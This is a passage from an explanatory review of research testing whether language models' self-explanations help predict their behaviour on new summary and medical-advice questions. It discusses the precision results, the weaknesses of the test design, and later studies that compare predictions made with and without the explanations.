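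Precision is higher for summaries than for medical suggestions in seven of the eight comparisons and equal in the eighth, where Llama answered first. Generality is also higher for summaries, at about 0.6 in the larger test, compared with 0.2 for medical suggestions. Limpijankit and colleagues think models may describe their behaviour better in tasks that depend on skill than in tasks that depend on knowledge. They also suggest that explaining first works better for summaries, but the human judgements show the opposite. The human test used only about 15 explanations of each kind, so the question is open.

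The medical results are harder to interpret because the test worked less well. GPT-4 Turbo correctly divided only 57% of the medical explanations, compared with 96% of those for summaries. Only 52 of the 90 new medical questions contained all the required details, compared with 74 of 76 news articles. As a check, the researchers gave the model its original explanation when it answered the new inputs, and precision rose to 1.00. They conclude that low precision comes from the model's failure to follow its explanation, not from the test.

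But a model may be right not to repeat its earlier advice. In one of the paper's examples, a person with chest pain during exercise mentions a new supplement high in caffeine. The original symptoms are all still there, so the question qualifies, but the sensible advice is now to stop taking the supplement. The test would count the changed advice as a failure of the original explanation. A fairer test would use new questions without details that should change the advice.

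The scores for summaries are high, but people might have predicted the summaries well without the explanations. Limpijankit and colleagues told the models to keep these explanations abstract, and a reader hardly needs an explanation to expect that a news summary will mention the key event. They conclude that the explanations help people predict the summaries, but they did not measure how well people predict without them.

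Two later studies add this comparison. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), the predictor sees the original question, the model's answer and a new question, and guesses the model's new answer, first without the explanation and then with it. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also uses two rounds, with both people and language models as predictors, and compares several ways of writing the new questions. The result depends heavily on which questions are used. "Can sparrows fly?" would count as a success for "all birds can fly" in the original test, but the explanation adds nothing because nearly everyone would guess the model's answer without it. The penguin question can show a gain or a loss, because the explanation changes what the reader predicts.
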